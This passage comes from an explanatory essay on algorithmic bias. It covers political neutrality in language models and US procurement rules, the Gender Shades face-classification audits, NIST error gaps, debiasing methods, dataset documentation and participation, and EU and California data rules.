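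They did disagree about how much of the problem data explain. LeCun held that data were the primary cause in modern systems, which a short exchange on Twitter could not test. His own example shows why it is hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. Suppose a blurred picture fits white and Black faces equally well, and 70% of the matching faces in the training data are white. A program that always returns the most likely face will return a white one every time, while a program that picks at random among the matches will return a Black face 30% of the time. If 70% is also the true share in the population, the sample is accurate, and the programs differ only because they use different rules for choosing a face.

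LeCun said that training on data from Senegal would make everyone look African. This supports his claim that data affect the result, but it also suggests that changing the data could move the error to other people instead of removing it. In a commentary on the case, the technology publisher O'Reilly concluded that developers need to consider which applications they should build as well as which training data to use.

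### Can a language model be politically neutral?

The same difficulty has become a practical problem for chatbot developers. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a position paper for the leading machine-learning conference ICML, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can avoid favouring some political views over others. They reason that a moderate view is still a view, that saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and that even the ideal of neutrality relies on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. They add that training data and human ratings carry political leanings, and that a model whose answers vary at random can be neutral on average and still take a side in a particular conversation.

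"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It" follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. It argues that developers should still aim for some neutrality and describes eight ways to approximate it.

| Approximation | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer. | People may miss information they need, such as what their rights are. |
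| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering. | Stating the current budget can look like approval of it. |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views. | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable. |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side but labels the answer as biased. | The answer may still influence people. |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike. | It cannot adapt to what a user wants. |
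| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own views. | It may reinforce those views. |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings. | The leanings remain. |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among models with different leanings. | Most models at the time leaned the same way. |

Some of these forms of neutrality conflict. A model can't both treat all users alike and mirror each user's views, just as a college can't satisfy both of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions when they require different decisions. But several are achievable and testable. To test one form of uniform neutrality, you could ask a model where to register to vote, once as a user in a conservative state and once as a user in a liberal one, and compare how helpful the answers are. The paper's argument is therefore persuasive against the possibility of a model with no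 standpoint at all, but not against the possibility of one that is neutral in some stated respect. Fisher and colleagues accept a version of this reply, allowing that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

Fisher and colleagues also tested four models, all now old. On questions about political opinions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. Someone who thinks human rights are open to debate would score Claude higher, so the results depend heavily on the standard used. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and two people who checked a small sample agreed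 with it 75% of the time.

The US government now requires the language models it buys to be neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and that December the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply it. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and says developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

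The ban on intentional judgments is narrower than a demand for neutral data. It may not cover the left-leaning balance that Ceron and colleagues found in several training corpora, since nobody may have intended it. But it requires agencies to judge developers' intentions, which Fisher and colleagues say nobody can fully know. In practice, agencies must rely on documents. OMB requires them to ask vendors for a usage policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask about training, instructions built into the system, and tests with pairs of political questions, which resemble a check for uniform neutrality. OMB also allows for fitness for purpose, noting that truth-seeking probably matters more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

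The two principles can conflict. If one party accepts a scientific finding and another rejects it, a model that gives both positions equal weight may look neutral but mislead people about the evidence. OMB does not define "ideological dogmas". Trump's order gives one example, DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), which OMB leaves out when it restates the principle. Naming only one side's ideology is an odd way to define neutrality, although the rule's general wording would apply to other ideologies too.

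Agencies have since applied the policy differently. A May 2026 procurement letter from the Department of Energy (2026) repeated both principles as rules that agencies must enforce. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, included them in a draft contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to parts of the draft. The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) found that GSA had removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that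 some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work.

The day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon's purchasing office took the opposite approach, sending out contract templates based on both principles and telling staff that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The templates are adaptable, so the requirements can still vary between purchases.

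GSA's change avoids some of the conflict because contractors can often check an answer's accuracy without first deciding what counts as neutral between political parties. But the government keeps the right to test models for "bias", "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and to suspend a model at any time. A contractor whose model presents several views on human rights, as Claude did, can't tell from those words whether the model would pass.

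## Which responses have reduced bias, and which have not?

A contractor can't prove that a model meets a standard nobody has spelled out. The best-known success against algorithmic bias started from a standard anyone could check: a program should make about equally few mistakes for each group of people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) applied this standard to three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Developers could build these programs into their own products.

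### The Gender Shades audits

People who call for better data assume that a dataset is missing something that more careful collection could add. This was plausible for faces, since Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in one well-known test collection and 86.2% of those in another had lighter skin.

The researchers therefore built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and where most people had either very dark or very light skin. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker". They used skin type rather than race because people in the same racial category can look very different and the categories vary between countries. They inferred each politician's gender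 from names, titles and appearance.

| Share of faces misclassified, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The last column depends on who is in the test. One of the older collections contained 4.4% darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. If IBM's program had made errors at the same rates there, its overall error rate would have been

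$$0.044(34.7) + 0.160(12.0) + 0.202(7.1) + 0.594(0.3) \approx 5.1\%$$

which is less than half of what it was on the new benchmark. Someone who saw only that figure would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

Poor photographs do not fully explain the gaps. The South African parliament's portraits were consistent and showed members of every skin type, yet Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them and nobody else. Skin colour may not be the whole cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes and ways of presenting gender.

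Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results of their first audit, *Gender Shades*, to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, the following February. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
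|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Errors for everyone else also fell or stayed about the same, so the companies did not close the gap by making their programs worse for men or lighter-skinned people. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the audit named several competitors at once, since none wanted to be the last to respond. They are probably right, because all three released new versions within seven months and two mentioned the study when they did. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how much those two had improved without being named.

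It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better data. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data, but no company published what it had trained on, and each could have changed its training method at the same time. When IBM repeated the test itself, it reported an error rate of only 3.46% for darker-skinned women, because it counted only answers in which the program had more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found an error rate of 17%. A customer who also uses every answer should expect a rate closer to theirs.

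### Error gaps in face recognition today

A program that guesses gender well may still be bad at telling people apart. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests programs that determine whether two photographs show the same person. Such a program calculates a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. It can miss a true match or wrongly match two different people.

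In 2019 NIST found that most of the face recognition programs it tested performed differently for different groups. For many of them, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common among Asian and African-American faces as among white ones. The programs have since become far more accurate overall. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by the scientist who runs NIST's tests, describes "broad durable gains" and attributes the remaining missed matches mainly to very poor pictures, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries.

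Large gaps in false matches remain. In one of Grother's charts from June 2026, a program compares men aged 20 to 35 using one threshold worldwide. It wrongly matches two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. In another from that month, the testers set a search program to return a wrong person in 1 of every 500 searches overall. The rate was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. These are single examples, and programs differ a great deal.

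According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on picture quality, and a camera that underexposes dark skin can cause them. False matches between strangers occur even in excellent pictures. One possible cause is training data with too few people from a group, in which case more varied data should help. NIST tests programs without seeing how the companies trained them, so its results cannot show how often this is the cause.

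Whether bias has fallen depends partly on how it is measured. Out of a million comparisons, the program in the first chart would wrongly match about 42 pairs of Polish men and 645 pairs of Ghanaian men. A new version that made 90% fewer errors for both groups would wrongly match about 4 Polish pairs and 65 Ghanaian pairs. Ghanaian men would be much better off, but their error rate would still be about fifteen times that of Polish men. The news is better for programs that estimate age from a face. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that both the errors and the differences between groups were shrinking in the newest programs.

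A team that wants varied data may fail to get it. In *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) use their interviews with 18 dataset makers to advise others. The IKEA Assembly team had difficulty recruiting women, who made up only a quarter of the people it filmed. Most participants were students from the team's own computer science department. An existing program for tracking body positions then did worse on the women in these recordings than on the men. Orr and Crawford present this as a consequence of the imbalance, but the program had learned from other datasets. The IKEA team suspected that those datasets lacked variety in clothing, such as the headscarves some participants wore. If so, the recordings revealed a flaw in the data used to train the program.

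### Biased data or biased programmers?

Separating the effect of data from that of the people who use them requires varying the data while keeping the task the same, as Bo Cowgill and colleagues did in the 2020 field experiment *Biased Programmers?*. About 400 AI engineers wrote programs to predict people's scores on a mathematics test. The researchers randomly gave each engineer either a skewed training sample or a better one. Some engineers also received a reminder about bias, technical advice or different incentives. The researchers then checked 8.2 million predictions against the real scores of about 20,000 people.

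Most of the bias in the predictions came from the skewed data. About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers who received it worked harder and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of engineers from different groups improved accuracy.

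This is good evidence for the common picture of bias, at least where that picture fits. Everyone in the experiment had taken the same test, so the researchers knew the true scores and could say exactly what the skewed sample had left out. The same experiment would be much harder to run on crime, because nobody has a full list of offenders to compare with the arrests. The engineers were also working on a task someone else had set, so the experiment did not measure how much bias enters when people decide what a program should predict. That choice accounted for most of the gap in the health algorithm.

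### Changing the model

Balancing a dataset works only for the things somebody has labelled. Tianlu Wang and colleagues showed this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), using photographs labelled with objects or activities and with the gender of the people in them. They trained models to predict the objects or activities, then tested how well a second program could guess gender from those predictions and from the correct labels. It guessed more accurately from the predictions. When the researchers balanced the data so that each label appeared equally often with men and women, the trained models still strengthened the link with gender about as much as before.

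One explanation is that the photographs contain things nobody has labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures, so the model learns to associate children with cooking. It wrongly predicts "cooking" for 50% of the non-cooking pictures that contain a child and 10% of those that don't. If children appear in 40% of the non-cooking pictures of women and 20% of those of men, the model will make this mistake for 26% of those pictures of women and 18% of those of men, even though the cooking label is balanced.

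Wang and colleagues therefore changed the training. While the model learned its task, a second network tried to guess gender from the model's internal calculations, and training rewarded the model for making this hard:

$$\text{penalty} = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{gender}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the model's errors on objects or activities, $L_{\text{gender}}$ measures the second network's errors in guessing gender, and $\lambda$ is the weight the developer gives to hiding gender. Training this way reduced the strengthened association and kept most of the accuracy. The method needs gender labels during training, and the developer has to choose $\lambda$, so it replaces some decisions about data with decisions about the model.

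Sara Hooker argues more broadly in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that bias also depends on how developers build a model. Developers often shrink a finished model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone, for instance by deleting most of its weights. Overall accuracy may hardly change, but the extra errors fall disproportionately on kinds of examples that were rare in the training data. Training methods that protect privacy can have a similar effect, because they limit how much a model can learn from any single example. Two developers with the same data can therefore produce models that treat a minority quite differently.

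These design choices cause harm partly because the data are uneven, so improving the data still matters. But developers need not wait for perfect data. Those who lack the labels needed to balance a dataset can still choose a method that does less harm to performance on rare examples.

Fixes of this sort can also go wrong. Paullada and colleagues report that removing misleading cues from a model or its data has sometimes made the model less accurate. They also describe how researchers rearranged a benchmark of questions about pictures so that models could no longer succeed by learning which answers were common. Other researchers then did well on it with randomly generated answers. Paullada and colleagues add that no correction of this type helps if the task itself makes no sense.

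### Documenting datasets

Improving data and improving models are both attempts to remove a fault. Documentation is based on the idea that every dataset has limits, and that people can avoid some harm if they know them. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that each dataset come with a datasheet, named after the sheets that describe an electronic component's characteristics and recommended use. The dataset's maker would answer questions about why it exists, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it.

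Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed "data statements" for language datasets in 2018. A data statement records which variety of a language a dataset contains, who spoke or wrote it, in what situation, and who annotated it. A developer in Lagos could learn from one that the people who wrote and annotated a comment filter's training data were nearly all American, and test the filter on Nigerian English before using it.

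Eun Seo Jo and Gebru's *Lessons from Archives* (2020) asks dataset makers to do more than fill in a form. Archivists use mission statements, written collecting policies and professional codes of ethics to decide in advance what to collect, while dataset makers more often take whatever is available. Jo and Gebru recommend that dataset makers borrow from archives, for instance by letting communities manage records about themselves and by pooling money between institutions. This would be expensive. An archive can employ people to look after its records for decades, but a research team often disbands when its paper comes out.

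Dataset makers often leave documentation incomplete. In a 2024 study of 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets, Xinyu Yang and colleagues found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had descriptions with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on what to consider before using the data contained the least text. The study doesn't show whether popular datasets attract better descriptions or good descriptions attract users. According to Orr and Crawford, documentation is also difficult because nobody can vouch for a whole dataset when different people build different parts of it.

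Even complete documents would have to change what people do, and there is less evidence on whether they do. In Karen Boyd's 2021 study, 23 engineers thought aloud while working with a dataset she had chosen for its ethical problems. The eleven who also received a datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The sample was small, and the engineers knew someone was watching them. The study also did not measure whether their models became less biased, and a team that notices a problem may still lack the time or authority to fix it.

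### Working with the people affected

The maker of a dataset decides what to record in its datasheet. Some researchers want the people a dataset describes, or those its use may harm, to help build it. Paullada and colleagues mention a famous diabetes dataset that shows what can happen when they don't. It came from studies of the Akimel O'odham, an Indigenous community in Arizona, and programmers have used it thousands of times as an exercise. The community's long participation in research had not significantly reduced its rates of obesity or diabetes.

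Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, studied Tattle, a group in India that builds datasets about online abuse with people who have faced it or who help others deal with it, such as social workers, journalists and activists. One of the researchers worked with the group for eight months in 2024 and interviewed 12 contributors and staff. She also helped with the projects, so the study is partly an insider's account.

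One dataset is a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on how severe each is and why it is harmful. The other is a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether chatbots respond safely on hate and sexual violence. For the prompts, 23 contributors met in up to six 90-minute online workshops. Tattle let them see the material only during the workshops and offered them counselling.

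Tattle's contributors could change the categories they worked with, unlike Gonzalo, the annotator who had to follow a client's idea of hatred. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as a job, and Tattle added "profession" to its categories. They also argued that the prompts should cover sexual violence in general, whereas the original category had covered only sex-related crimes.

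Tattle paid about $13.50 an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate in India, and later shared out leftover budget money. If all 23 people had attended every workshop, their pay would have totalled about $4,200, or $2.10 per prompt, before staff costs and counselling. At that rate, a dataset the size of Civil Comments, with 1.8 million comments, would cost nearly $4 million. Tattle's staff learned that funders were unlikely to support larger datasets made this way.

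Tattle also wanted contributors to help decide who could use the data and on what terms, but most of them thought that was Tattle's job. Some faced more urgent dangers than online abuse. Most favoured giving the slur list to social media companies for free, even those who thought this was unfair, because they hoped it would protect people. Participation therefore did not produce the collective control that some of its advocates want, but contributors did say what they preferred, so it would be odd to call it a failure.

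Chandhiramowuli and colleagues showed that contributors changed what the datasets record, but they did not test any models. A filter built on the slur list would probably catch abuse that an English list would miss. Researchers could test this by running one filter with Tattle's list and another with a translated English list on new Hindi comments, then having Hindi speakers from several groups judge the results. The judges might disagree, and researchers would learn more by recording the disagreements than by taking a vote.

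### Withdrawing a dataset, or not building it

Sometimes the makers of a dataset conclude that they can't repair it. TinyImages took its categories from the same dictionary as ImageNet. ImageNet's makers removed only part of their dataset, but the makers of TinyImages withdrew theirs entirely after Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu examined it. In June 2019 Duke University took down DukeMTMC, surveillance footage from eight campus cameras, after journalists and researchers reported that the people in it had not consented.

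Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove the copies that others have already made. Paullada and colleagues cite research by Kenneth Peng, who found that hundreds of papers still used or cited face datasets months after their withdrawal. Copies of DukeMTMC were still free to download. Paullada and colleagues think a central list of withdrawn datasets would help only if researchers had a reason to check it, for example if journals rejected papers that used those datasets. Withdrawal alone also doesn't change models already trained on the data.

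For some tasks, the only adequate response is not to build the dataset. Paullada and colleagues discuss a program that was supposed to tell from a photograph whether someone is gay. Its training pictures came from dating sites, and an audit found that it had learned to spot stereotypical choices in grooming and self-presentation. Collecting more faces would not have helped, because there is no reason to think that a face shows whether someone is gay. Another of their examples is a 2020 competition to predict how German students ranked by IQ scores and grades, using their short written answers. Ciston similarly advises people working with datasets to "pause or even stop a project if needed".

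A task can also be a bad idea even if it is feasible. In June 2020, during protests against racism in American policing, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon stopped selling the technology to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until there was a federal law. Several American cities had already banned or restricted its use. Accuracy can't have been the only concern, because Microsoft had almost closed its gap, although IBM's was still the largest of the three programs that both audits tested.

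If nobody builds a system, the decision it was meant to help with still remains. In a hospital with no algorithm for choosing patients who need extra care, doctors will choose, and doctors in the health study had corrected little of the algorithm's bias when they could overrule it. The case for not building a system is therefore strongest where nobody needs the decision, as with guessing strangers' sexuality.

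### Rules in Europe and California

Most of these responses are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act makes some of them compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 10 requires developers to manage their training and test data to suit the system's purpose. They must consider their design choices, where the data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is close to the question Jacobs and Wallach want developers to ask about proxies.

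Developers must examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Act also lets developers process sensitive information, such as people's ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. Without that permission, developers could be required to look for racial bias without being allowed to use the data they need to find it.

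Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet, so there is no evidence of whether it reduces bias. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 10, to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 10's effect will depend largely on what regulators accept as "sufficiently representative", since a dataset can represent the population well and still record arrests rather than crimes.

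Two other rules require developers to publish information about training data. The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a similar document from anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, with a few exceptions.

| Rule | What developers must describe | Must they act on bias? | Who sees it |
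|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 10 | Design choices, origin, labelling, cleaning, assumptions, gaps | Yes | Mainly regulators |
| EU, training summary | Main datasets and websites, user data, machine-written data, some processing steps | No | Everyone |
| California, AB 2013 | Sources or owners, kinds of data and labels, cleaning and its purpose, dates, machine-written data | No | Everyone |

The European Commission can fine developers that do not publish a proper summary. California's AB 2013 sets no penalty, so enforcement will probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices. xAI sued to block AB 2013 just before it took effect, arguing that it forced developers to reveal trade secrets. Both laws require only summaries, which protects developers' secrets but limits what outsiders can learn.

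In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that rules on both sides of the Atlantic wrongly focus on models and their uses, when some of the worst faults of generative AI come from the datasets. She compares very large datasets to roads and power lines, because many other activities come to depend on them and people stop noticing how they work until something breaks.

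Much of the text and many of the pictures on the web come from platforms that collect data on users' behaviour and encourage whatever content keeps users active. Cohen argues that models trained on this material reproduce its patterns, including antisocial ones. She considers regulating the largest datasets as public utilities, like water companies, but concludes that this would not be enough. Utility law works well for making companies share what they control, but much less well for governing what goes into it. Cohen wants rules that require companies to disclose how they build their datasets, stop them from building them in distorting or wasteful ways, and support more democratic alternatives.

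Article 10 is a partial exception to her complaint, since it regulates datasets directly, though only for high-risk systems and only from 2027. Her causal claim also needs testing. A model trained on social media posts may well be ruder than one trained on encyclopedias, but developers also train chatbots on people's ratings, which can change how a model behaves. To learn how much of the platforms' influence remains after that, researchers would have to train models on text from different sources and then give them the same later training.

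### Does disclosure change anything?

A sceptic could say that datasheets, summaries and AB 2013 disclosures only record choices developers have already made. A company can publish an accurate account of a bad dataset and keep using it. Developers can also describe a choice accurately but leave out important facts. For example, if C4's developers had to describe their list of obscene words under AB 2013, they could write that they had used it to remove offensive pages, without mentioning that it had also removed many pages in African American English.

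The objection is right about documents that nobody uses. But Dodge and colleagues could measure what the list removed because C4's makers had said which list they used and how they applied it. Other developers could then decide not to use the list. Outsiders could not repeat that test on most commercial models.

The companies examined in the Gender Shades audits disclosed almost nothing about their data. Buolamwini and Gebru could still show which products were failing and for whom, because they needed only access to the programs, a suitable benchmark of faces, and the freedom to publish companies' names beside their error rates. Within months, the named companies had reduced the errors. But the audits could not show why the programs had failed, so it remains unclear how much of the improvement came from better data.
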